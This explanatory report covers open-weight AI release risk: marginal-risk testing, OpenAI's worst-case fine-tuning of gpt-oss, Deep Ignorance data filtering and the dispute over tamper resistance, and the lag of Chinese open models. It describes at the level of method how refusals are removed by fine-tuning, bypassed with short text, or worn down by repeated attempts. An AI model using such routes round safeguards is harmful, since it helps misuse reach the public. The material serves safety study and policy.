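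The first step, describing the attacker, is hard because terms like "novice" or "terrorist group" cover very different people. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, suggests describing attackers by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The developer would fix the description before testing the model, so that it couldn't pick a conveniently weak attacker after seeing the results. Medical researchers register their analysis before a trial for a similar reason.

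### The test applied to software flaws

Kapoor and colleagues analyzed the risk of attackers using a model to find software flaws automatically. These attackers range from lone hackers to states, and many already had good tools in 2024, such as fuzzers, which feed a program large amounts of unusual input until something breaks. Defenders can run the same tools on their own software, surround it with several layers of protection and pay outsiders who report flaws.

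Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated this work with an open model. They also doubted that keeping a model closed would help much, because looking for flaws is ordinary security work and a provider can't easily tell a criminal from an engineer. New defences seemed feasible, since researchers had already used language models to help a popular fuzzer test more code. They concluded that the marginal risk was low, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that more capable models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

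The last assumption looks much weaker in late 2026. Closed models such as GPT-6.2 Astra can now break into a hardened test network cheaply. Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. An open model with Astra's hacking ability would add far more risk than any open model could in 2024. The NCSC says that attackers already use open models, but there is still little direct evidence of harm from them.

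The fifth step can change the result completely. Suppose that attackers find 100 usable flaws a year and defenders fix 60 of them in time, which leaves 40. A newly published model then raises the number found to 160:

- If defenders still fix 60%, 64 flaws remain, so the release adds 24.
- If defenders use the model too and fix 75%, 40 remain, so the release adds none.
- If the extra work overwhelms defenders and they fix only half, 80 remain, twice as many as before.

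The marginal risk is different for other kinds of misuse. An open model can write phishing emails, but existing filters can catch such emails whether a person or a model wrote them. Kapoor and colleagues found a considerable marginal risk for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Photo editing software had long made such pictures possible, but open image models let people without editing skills produce them on a phone or laptop, and had already caused harm in several cases. Nobody can withdraw the models already in circulation, though platforms can remove the pictures and the model versions adapted to make them.

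Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the test covers only known threats and does not weigh the risk of a release against its benefits. The test also doesn't establish what a developer should do when evidence is missing, as it usually was in 2024. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. A lack of evidence is therefore a weak reason to release model weights, which can't be recalled once published.

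### The case for open release

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists the benefits of openness, as Kapoor and colleagues had done earlier. It is a joint work of Concordia AI, a social enterprise for AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer with a commercial interest in open release. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) is more cautious. It describes how malicious actors could use open models for disinformation, targeted phishing and attacks on critical infrastructure, and examines other ways to achieve the aims of open release.

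Open release helps safety research because outside researchers need the weights for much of the work on how a model arrives at its answers. Published weights also stay available, whereas companies regularly retire their hosted models, after which nobody can repeat earlier experiments on them. A developer could instead meet the technical need by giving vetted researchers private access to the weights, but it would then be choosing its own critics. Some questions, such as where a model's biases come from, also require the training data.

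Open release lets an organisation run a model on its own computers, without sharing its data with the developer or depending on a supplier that could switch the model off. This benefit is smaller for the largest models, because most organisations would have to rent chips to run them and send their data to a hosting company, though they could choose which one.

Open models can also create a new kind of dependence. Tse and colleagues warn that if many products rely on the same few open models, a flaw in one model spreads to every product built on it, and nobody can force the products' makers to install a corrected version. Kapoor and colleagues expect more variety because companies can customise open models more than closed ones, although customising a model does not necessarily remove its original flaws.

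**Competition.** Kapoor and colleagues calculate that training Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at February 2024 cloud prices. Companies that could not afford this got the models for free. But open models do little to reduce concentration in the markets for chips and computing power, and Kapoor and colleagues say the economic benefits were largely undocumented. Özcan and colleagues cite a study projecting that open-source software will contribute about 2.2% to national GDP in the long run. This is only indirect evidence about open models, since most open-source software costs far less to make than a leading AI model and carries less risk.

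Open models let defenders such as hospitals and volunteer software projects look for their own weaknesses without asking a developer for permission. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, by contrast, limited access almost entirely to selected companies. Zhang doubts that defenders gain more than attackers, because an attacker needs only one flaw while a defender has to guard against all of them, and because defenders can't yet fully trust AI tools in critical systems. In an early survey that Zhang cites, experts also leaned towards the view that attackers would gain more, at least in the short term. Kapoor and colleagues reply that defenders know their own systems better and can use AI to spot attacks at machine speed. Which side gains more probably depends on how quickly defenders can install fixes.

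Open release makes power over AI less concentrated. The developer of a closed model decides alone what the model may do for millions of users. Publishing the weights lets others make different choices, and Bengio and colleagues add that people in poorer regions could otherwise miss out on the benefits of AI. But users can also remove safeguards that almost everyone wants, such as those against help with biological weapons. A developer can't give users the freedom to make their own choices without also letting them make dangerous ones, unless it keeps the dangerous knowledge out of the model.

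### The case against open release

**Users can remove an open model's safeguards.** Tse and colleagues report that a small number of harmful training examples can undo a model's safety training. One skilled team can then publish the altered version for everyone else. Kapoor and colleagues reply that closed models have a similar weakness, since customers have removed safeguards through the fine-tuning services that some companies sell. But a company can close such a service or ban the customer.

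The developer of an open model can't see how people use it or make sure that they label its output. Supporters of openness can answer that monitoring closed models works only if the provider recognises misuse, which is hard when the same request could come from a criminal or an engineer. Companies that host open models can also do some monitoring, but a serious attacker would presumably run the model privately.

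Supporters of open release accept that a developer cannot recall a model's weights once they are published, but argue that this matters little if the model adds hardly any risk. However, the developer judges that risk at release, and over the following years others may find better ways to fine-tune the model or connect it to more powerful tools. For this reason, Tse and colleagues want developers to judge an open model by the most that a well-resourced attacker could get out of it, not by how it behaves when first published. OpenAI tried to measure this upper limit before it published its gpt-oss models in 2025.

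### How small risks add up

Even an accurate test can mislead developers if they apply it to one release at a time. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up to a large one, even if each seems acceptable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the term "slippery slope" for judging each open release against the one before.

Suppose criminals carry out 100 successful attacks a year without AI. Suppose also that a developer may publish a model if it raises the number of successful attacks by no more than 10% over what existing models already allow, and that every new model raises it by exactly 10%.

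| Release | Attacks a year before | Attacks a year after | Increase over the previous release | Increase over a world without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100 | 110 | 10% | 10% |
| 5th | 146 | 161 | 10% | 61% |
| 10th | 236 | 259 | 10% | 159% |
| 20th | 612 | 673 | 10% | 573% |

Suppose there are 100 attacks, and a model passes the test if it raises the current number by no more than 10%. Twenty models released one after another could all pass, but together make attacks almost seven times as common. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in absolute numbers, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. A limit of ten extra attacks per release would slow the growth, but the total would still triple to 300 after twenty releases.

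The example assumes that each model is more capable than the last and that defences never improve. A model that only matched an existing one would add little risk, because attackers could already use the existing one. If better defences also prevented 10% of attacks after each release, the total would fall to about 82 after twenty releases. Risk therefore accumulates only when new capabilities outpace new defences. A developer can't tell whether this is happening from its latest model alone.

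Some critics reject the concept of marginal risk entirely. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* argues that the concept justifies unacceptable risks by letting each developer consider only its own contribution. One commenter imagines three developers that each have an independent 80% chance of causing a disaster. With two of them, the chance of at least one disaster is 96%, and the third raises it to 99.2%. The third could truthfully say that it added only 3.2 percentage points, even though its own system had an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

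This is a good argument against using marginal risk as an excuse, but the measure still has a use. A government deciding whether to block a particular model needs to know what blocking it would achieve. It also needs a separate estimate of the total risk.

### What counts as already available

The result of the test depends on the baseline against which the developer compares its model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the riskiest models already available. It finds that developers are inconsistent about which they use.

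A fixed pre-AI baseline shows how risk accumulates across releases. In the example above, a ceiling of 150 attacks a year would have blocked the fifth release. But if other developers had already pushed the total past 150, a careful developer could not bring it back down by withholding its own model. The post-AI baseline is therefore better for estimating what one release would change, and the pre-AI baseline is better for judging whether the total has become too high.

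Companies have an obvious reason to prefer the baseline that includes their competitors. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon referred to such comparisons in their safety policies. They point out that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to relax safety rules by arguing that a competitor had caused more deaths.

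Meta's policy of February 2025 counted a model as critical only if the catastrophe in question would not happen without "this particular model". If two companies published equally dangerous models, neither would meet that definition, because attackers could use the other one. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes a worse version, in which companies also consider models they expect from competitors. Each company could then act recklessly because it expects the others to do so.

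According to Williams and colleagues, a second dangerous model leaves the risk of misuse unchanged only if attackers already know about the first model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two together. The last condition is unlikely to hold, because models have different strengths. Accidents differ from misuse in that harms such as bad medical advice increase with the number of people who use a poorly protected model.

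It is also unclear whether a closed model with imperfect safeguards counts as already available. If it does, publishing an equally capable model adds little risk. Kapoor and colleagues rightly warn against assuming that closed models are safe, but a safeguard that sometimes fails still makes misuse harder, to a degree that depends on what the attacker wants.

Astra refused 91.5% of attempts in OpenAI's hacking tests, so about one in twelve succeeded. If attempts were independent, an attacker who needed one answer would have a 59% chance of getting it within ten tries. An attacker who needed 50 answers would need almost 600 attempts on average, which would give OpenAI many chances to notice and close the account. With an altered open model, the same attacker could get all 50 answers without anyone watching.

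A closed model with leaky safeguards is therefore almost fully available to someone with one short question, but much less available to someone running a long operation. Developers should compare an open release with what attackers can get from closed models, after allowing for failed attempts, cost and the risk of exposure. Few outsiders could currently check such a comparison. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores every company it assessed below 25% on defining acceptable risk in terms outsiders can verify.

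### Staged, vetted and delayed release

A developer that is unsure about a model can share it in other ways before deciding whether to publish the weights:

- In a staged release, it widens access step by step and watches for problems.
- With vetted access, it lets approved researchers or security teams study the model under controlled conditions.
- With a gated download, it gives the weights only to approved users.
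- With delayed publication, it offers the model as a hosted service first and publishes the weights later, if at all.

Z.AI combined several of these options for GLM-5.3 in August 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, the company cited the risk of misuse and first let selected security partners test the model in a controlled setting. It then widened access through its API, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This gave defenders some time to use the model before attackers could run it privately.

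A trial period as a hosted service shows how people misuse a model while its safeguards and monitoring are in place, but attackers can remove both once they have the weights. A trial that reveals little misuse is therefore poor evidence that publishing the weights would be safe. Developers also have to test versions without safeguards, as Tse and colleagues recommend.

Delay is most useful if defenders use the time to prepare. Six months may be enough to fix many known software flaws, but probably not to build new defences against biological weapons. If a developer just waits until competitors have published similar models, the marginal risk of its own release falls only because the total risk has already risen.

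Gated downloads are the least secure option, as the LLaMA leak showed. Vetted access avoids such leaks if the weights stay on the developer's machines, but it doesn't provide the privacy, competition or independence that open weights offer. Tse and colleagues mention a possible compromise, in which developers train dangerous abilities into separate modules and leave them out of the published model. So far, researchers have shown this only at small scale.

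### Proposed rules for choosing between the options

Özcan and colleagues want developers to open a model only with credible evidence that they can manage its risks. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, whereas Kapoor and colleagues mostly ask critics to show that open models cause additional harm. Özcan and colleagues also point out that without a common standard, one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

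Tse and colleagues propose more detailed rules, which place each model in one of three zones based on where people will use it, who might misuse it, what it can do without safeguards, and how well society can withstand the harm. The danger thresholds are lower for open models than for closed ones, because the developer of an open model can't step in after release.

| Zone | Risk | What the developer should do |
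|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even if others alter the model | Publish the weights with documentation and watch for reports of harm |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with further safeguards | Use staged, vetted or gated release, or host the model while assessing whether to publish its weights |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend or postpone the release |

The framework treats altered versions of a model as part of the risk from the start, which improves on judging the model only as released. But it relies on an overall judgement instead of measurable limits, so two developers could put the same model in different zones. Z.AI would also classify its own products, and it has a commercial reason to prefer the green zone.

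The framework also doesn't fully solve the problem of accumulating risk. It recommends the most intensive checks for models that exceed the best closed ones, and lighter checks for those well below them. As closed models improve, a model with the same dangerous abilities would therefore get lighter checks each year. Tse and colleagues recognise the danger and ask developers to review cumulative trends periodically, but they set no limit on total risk and don't say who should act when it becomes too high.

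## Fine-tuning experiments on gpt-oss and Deep Ignorance

Before publishing an open-weight model, developers usually test how often it refuses dangerous requests. These tests are poor evidence of what people could later do with the model, because anyone who downloads the weights can retrain them. Two studies from August 2025 addressed this problem. OpenAI made its open-weight model, gpt-oss, as dangerous as it could before deciding whether to publish it. A team from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford University left certain knowledge out of training to try to build models that are hard to make dangerous.

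### Why refusals are weak evidence

Malicious fine-tuning can teach a model new skills or remove its refusals, so that it shares dangerous knowledge it already has. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried both on gpt-oss in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. An extra round of training cut the model's refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero without making it noticeably worse at difficult science questions. Others had already published "uncensored" versions of several open models.

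Some attackers can bypass a model's safeguards without retraining it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that Moonshot released in autumn 2026, complied with only 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that it complied with up to 99.4% when its safeguards were bypassed. A developer therefore has to assume that attackers will get past the model's refusals, and assess what it can do without them.

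### How OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss dangerous

Wallace and colleagues studied the larger of the two gpt-oss models, which has about 120 billion weights. They assumed an attacker who had expertise in machine learning, good training software and at least a million dollars for computing, but who lacked the means to build such a model from scratch. They played this attacker themselves, with the reinforcement-learning software OpenAI uses to train its reasoning models.

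For biology, the researchers trained the model to search the web while it worked on problems. They also gave it extra practice at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, where it was furthest behind human experts. For hacking, they used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately flawed system to find a hidden piece of text. They blocked websites that contained the solutions. They did not try to improve the model's ability to do AI research, which OpenAI also tracks as a danger, because they thought the model was far below the level of concern and that a little more training would not change that.

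They compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3 and the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 that does not refuse requests, to approximate what an attacker could get by evading a closed model's safeguards.

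### The biology scores

| Test | What it measures | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with the open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Know-how that is hard to find in publications | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long written answers about biological threats | Lower | No clear difference |
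| TroubleshootingBench | Solving problems with unpublished laboratory procedures | Lower | Clearly higher |

On the written answers, the fine-tuned model scored above the experts' baseline of about 20%. The released version scored zero because it refused to answer, so testing only that version would have been misleading. Despite the extra training, the fine-tuned model did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

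Zhang puts gpt-oss 1.2 points below o3 on tacit knowledge rather than one point above, possibly because the figures refer to different versions. Either way, the two models were almost equal on that test. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies risks from biotechnology, also ran four tests with OpenAI. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing.

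Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the three open models, so their comparison probably underestimates what attackers could already do with those models and makes gpt-oss look relatively more dangerous than it was. When a developer has a commercial interest in releasing its model, overstating the added danger is safer than understating it.

### The hacking scores

After training on hacking challenges, gpt-oss scored slightly higher on professional-level challenges, but the change was within the margin of error, and every version of the model scored below o3. In five simulated computer networks, no model completed any task without hints.

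Most of the improvement in biology had come from removing refusals and adding web browsing. Neither helped with hacking, because the original gpt-oss never refused these tasks and browsing rarely turned up anything useful. The model failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused tools and gave up too early on promising ideas, not because it lacked hacking knowledge. Wallace and colleagues tried other ways of improving it, but none added more than four percentage points.

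An attacker could also let the model try the same task many times. Wallace and colleagues estimated the share of challenges it would solve within k attempts as

1 − (1 − p)ᵐ, with m = kᵅ

where p is the chance of success on one attempt and α allows for a model's tendency to repeat its mistakes. If p is 5%, ten independent attempts (α = 1) succeed 40% of the time, but with α at 0.5 the figure is only 15%. From the model's actual scores, they estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That may be practical for someone searching through downloaded code in private. On a live network, hundreds of failed attempts would probably attract attention.

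### The decision to release gpt-oss

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions behind the decision. The first was whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to reach the High level in biology and chemistry or in hacking. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the experiments and concluded that even OpenAI's own training methods had not raised the model to that level.

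The second question was whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. OpenAI found that on most tests another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. This finding applies to gpt-oss without malicious fine-tuning or web browsing, which is the fairest comparison with open models that had neither. But the fine-tuned version, which a serious attacker would want, was generally the most capable open model in the study.

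OpenAI published the gpt-oss weights in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might add a small amount of biological risk, and cautioned that their measurements were noisy. They recommended assessing absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

### Whether OpenAI's effort sets an upper limit

Few attackers in 2025 had training software as good as OpenAI's, so the study probably gave a reasonable estimate of what they could do with gpt-oss at the time. It is a weaker guide to what attackers can do later, because the published weights remain available while tools and training data improve.

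Wallace and colleagues list several ways they may have fallen short. Their training sets were fairly small and contained no real zero-days. They gave the model only basic tools, although earlier research had found that better supporting software helps with hacking. They also did not try putting back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

Attackers can also train an open model on a closed model's answers. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) reports that this can give the open model dangerous abilities even when the answers seem harmless, and that newer closed models are more useful for it. A developer can't fully test for this risk, because attackers may later use closed models that don't exist yet.

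The small gain from hacking training may also be due more to how the training was done than to the limits of open models. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) describes open models that researchers trained further for hacking, and finds that the results depend heavily on the training method. On a harder test, which requires turning a software flaw into a working attack, training raised one model's coverage of the tested abilities from 13% to 19%. Closed models such as Claude Mythos Preview still did better than the retrained open ones.

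The models in OpenAI's comparison are now out of date. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro ranks above OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra on a general index of AI ability. The index doesn't measure skill in biology or hacking, but few attackers would now choose gpt-oss as their starting point, so its release adds little risk today, whatever its upper limit is.

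For new releases, the same change makes OpenAI's conclusion much less reassuring. In 2025 a developer could fine-tune its open model as hard as possible and still end up below o3, a result OpenAI considered safe enough. A developer that does the same with a leading open model in late 2026 may well find the result dangerous. Even without any training in hacking, general progress tends to fix the weaknesses that held gpt-oss back at hacking, such as giving up too early. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might eventually reach the High level, and called for methods that prevent people from retraining models for certain tasks.

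### Earlier attempts at tamper resistance

Such methods aim for tamper resistance, meaning that a model's safeguards survive deliberate changes to its weights. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) explains that an attacker wants a model that complies with harmful requests and still works well. A defence can therefore succeed either by keeping the model from learning to comply or by ensuring that retraining ruins it.

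The best-known early attempt was TAR, from 2024, which trained a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks so that it would withstand real ones. Two other research groups found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly. It also made the model's writing less fluent and damaged abilities it was meant to preserve. Attackers could undo other methods of the period within a few hundred training steps, each a small update to the weights.

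These methods add safeguards after a model has learned the dangerous material. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) finds that newer safeguards make models somewhat safer but leave that knowledge in place. A little retraining may then be enough to bring it back.

### How Deep Ignorance removed the knowledge

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent language models from learning about biological threats at all. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. One model received all the data, while others received versions without documents related to biological threats.

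The filter worked in two stages. First, a program searched each document for words on a list of suspicious terms. More than 90% of the documents contained too few of them to need further checks. A small AI classifier then selected which of the rest to remove. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list flagged, about 8 to 9% of the total, including many harmless documents about biology.

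O'Brien and colleagues measured the results with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions that test fairly harmless knowledge related to biological threats. The original test is easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer correctly from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

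The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and general knowledge outside biology, but such tests may miss subtler damage. The models were also weak by the standards of 2025, because the team stopped training them once the unfiltered one could answer half the WMDP-Bio questions. O'Brien and colleagues did not turn them into chatbots or agents, so the study does not show how much filtering would impair a model that does complicated work.

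### How much retraining the filtered models resisted

The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than ten times what the best earlier safeguards withstood. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia articles also broke the earlier safeguards, but the filtered models learned nothing dangerous from those articles. This matters because many companies fine-tune open models for harmless purposes and could otherwise remove a safeguard by accident.

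However, 300 million tokens is only about 0.06% of what the models read in their original training. The retraining took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost about $100 at an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more at little extra cost.

They think finding good training data would be the harder part for an attacker. Creating the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would take rarer expertise to collect. These hurdles would hold back a lone amateur much more than a state.

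OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training. Yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability that had not had this reduction. This probably does not contradict the results above, because a model can still learn a subject from half as much text, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove the subject almost entirely.

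Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for behavior. O'Brien and colleagues found that another team's models, trained on data with toxic and generally harmful text removed, did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. They suggest that a model needs precise information to answer a question about virology, but no special knowledge to be rude or comply with a bad request. They also added false information about biological threats to the training data to try to confuse the model further, but this worked no better than filtering alone.

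### Putting the missing information in the prompt

A model that has never learned a fact can still use it if someone includes it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. When the prompt included the relevant summary, the filtered models answered well.

Adding an older safeguard called circuit breaking helped. It scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful topics, so the model did badly even when it was given the answer. But every combination of defences failed when the researchers both fine-tuned the models and supplied the summaries.

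O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right document could just read it, so the model may add little. This argument is convincing for a single fact but less so for a long project, in which a capable model could compare many papers, find contradictions and help someone who doesn't understand the papers. The models in the study could do little of this, but newer ones can take in far more text. Kimi K3.1 Pro accepts a million tokens at once, roughly 750,000 words.

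### The dispute over relearning speed

In October 2026 another team, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, questioned whether filtering had made the models tamper-resistant at all. Their paper, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, starts from the fact that different sets of weights can produce the same answers. Two such versions of a model contain the same information, but one may learn faster than the other, and an attacker can switch to the faster version before retraining. A guarantee that a model will relearn slowly therefore has to hold for its fastest-learning version. Showing that the model lacks certain information doesn't provide that guarantee. Rosati and colleagues constructed a simple mathematical example that has no information about a task and learns it in a single step.

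They then tested the actual Deep Ignorance models by retraining them for 293 steps, repeating each run three times. The table shows the scores on the questions used for retraining and on new questions.

| Model | Questions used for retraining | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, as published | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, with equivalent weights that learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |

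The change closed the whole gap on the first set of questions and more than half of the gap on the second. Rosati and colleagues also made the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one, without removing any of its knowledge. They call the original results "simply artifacts" of how the weights represent the model.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. There were only three runs, and the scores varied widely between them, with standard deviations of up to 5 percentage points for the models in the table and 7.6 for the slowed-down unfiltered model. The filtered model still scored lower on new questions, although the difference could be due to chance. The experiment was also much shorter than the 10,000-step attack in the original study, so it does not show that the filtered models would have failed there. Still, the results suggest that part of their apparent resistance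 may depend on the attacker using the weights as published. Developers should therefore not treat filtering as proof that a model will be slow to relearn.

### Stronger suppression on small models

Other researchers have tried to improve on filtering. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words instead of whole documents, which keeps more of the harmless text around them. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used the removed documents to make the model worse at the unwanted subject. Normal training changes the weights so that the model predicts text better. After every 50 of these steps, they added one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting them.

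They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of four sizes. The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers each model needed to be trained on before it could predict such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data.

| Number of weights | Filtering documents | Filtering words | Filtering, then unlearning after training | Filtering and suppression during training |
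|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

For the largest model, undoing suppression took about 20 times as much retraining as undoing document filtering alone. The advantage grew with model size, which is promising, although Glarou and Jaggi changed some settings for the largest model. General ability suffered little, but all the methods made the models worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine. A developer that suppressed knowledge of dangerous viruses might therefore also make its model less useful to ordinary biologists.

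Even the highest figure, 2.09 million tokens, is only about 0.01% of the tokens used in that model's original training. On medical exam questions, a long enough attack also left the suppressed models no more resistant than those with word-level filtering. Filtering documents looks far weaker here than in Deep Ignorance, but predicting medical papers as well as another model is a different task from answering difficult questions about biological threats. A leading open model is also more than a thousand times larger than any model Glarou and Jaggi tested, so the trend may not continue that far.

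### Filtering out hacking skill

Moonshot has tried filtering for a different danger on a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has about 3 trillion weights. It removed data about hacking from the model's training but kept general programming. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar version without these measures scored 90.5%. The filtered version failed about twice as often, but it still did better than the previous Kimi model.

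The result is much weaker than in Deep Ignorance, where the filtered models showed almost no knowledge of the subject on one of the tests. One reason is that Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so the filtering could not remove what K3 had already learned. Hacking is also harder to separate from useful skills. A model needs specialised facts to answer questions about a rare virus, but it can find many software flaws with only programming skill and persistence on long tasks, and removing those abilities would ruin the product.

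Other developers also filter their training data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose training data excluded malicious software and collections of known attack methods, and calls the model's ability to hack on its own "competent but clearly bounded".

Moonshot's comparison shows how filtering affected the released model, but not how quickly someone could restore the missing skill by fine-tuning, which Wallace and colleagues studied in gpt-oss. To test this, a developer has to make a more dangerous version of its own model. OpenAI did not publish its fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss, and Moonshot's less restricted version of Kimi would be worth more to a hacker than the public one. A developer that tests its open models properly therefore still has some weights to protect from theft.

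## Chinese open-weight releases from DeepSeek R1 to Kimi K3

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers, about four months after a closed model had reached the same level. Chinese companies have since published many of the strongest open-weight models. In early December 2026 the best of them was about three months behind the best closed model on one general index. Keeping a model's weights secret therefore keeps its abilities from others only until an open model catches up.

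### The main releases

The table lists the most relevant releases. Some of the assessments come from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models. The terms for R1 and GLM-5 follow Epoch AI's classification.

| Released | Model and developer | Size, terms or standing |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | R1 (DeepSeek) | 671 billion weights, no restrictions on use |
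| July 2025 | Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | 1 trillion weights; very large commercial products must display its name |
| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | The most capable Chinese model at the time, according to CAISI |
| February 2026 | GLM-5 (Z.ai) | No restrictions on use |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, according to CAISI |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 2.8 trillion weights; conditions for large hosting companies |
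| August 2026 | GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | At first only for selected security partners |
| November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | Nearly 3 trillion weights; the leading open-weight model on 3 December |
| December 2026 | Ergo (Amazon) | The leading American open-weight model |

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July, as it had promised. The licence is stricter than Kimi K2's; Willison (2026) quotes both in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. A company that sells access to hosted models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates earn more than $20 million in any 12 months. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* adds that a product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the name "Kimi K3". Companies can use the model internally without restriction, and the rule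 for hosting companies does not cover customer-service chatbots or AI features inside other products.

Under K3's license terms, a bank can run the model for its staff without asking permission, but a large cloud company has to negotiate with Moonshot. These terms protect Moonshot's hosting business but do little to prevent misuse.

### Measuring a lag in months

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag by counting the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched its score to when the open model's weights came out. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because 29 days had passed without a better open model. At release, R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95 and Ergo was 175.

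A lag measured on release day is therefore the shortest one for that model. Epoch AI avoids this problem by averaging the lag over every day of a period. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, it also recalculates its index many times from random samples of the test results, and counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations. Under this rule, the average lag was four months for January to May 2026, compared with three months for January 2023 to October 2025. Under a stricter rule, which requires the open model to score higher in Epoch AI's main estimate, the lag for 2026 was six months.

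CAISI puts models on a scale where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model solves half the tasks, a model 400 points above it would solve about 91%. CAISI then looks for the date when the best American models had the same score. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

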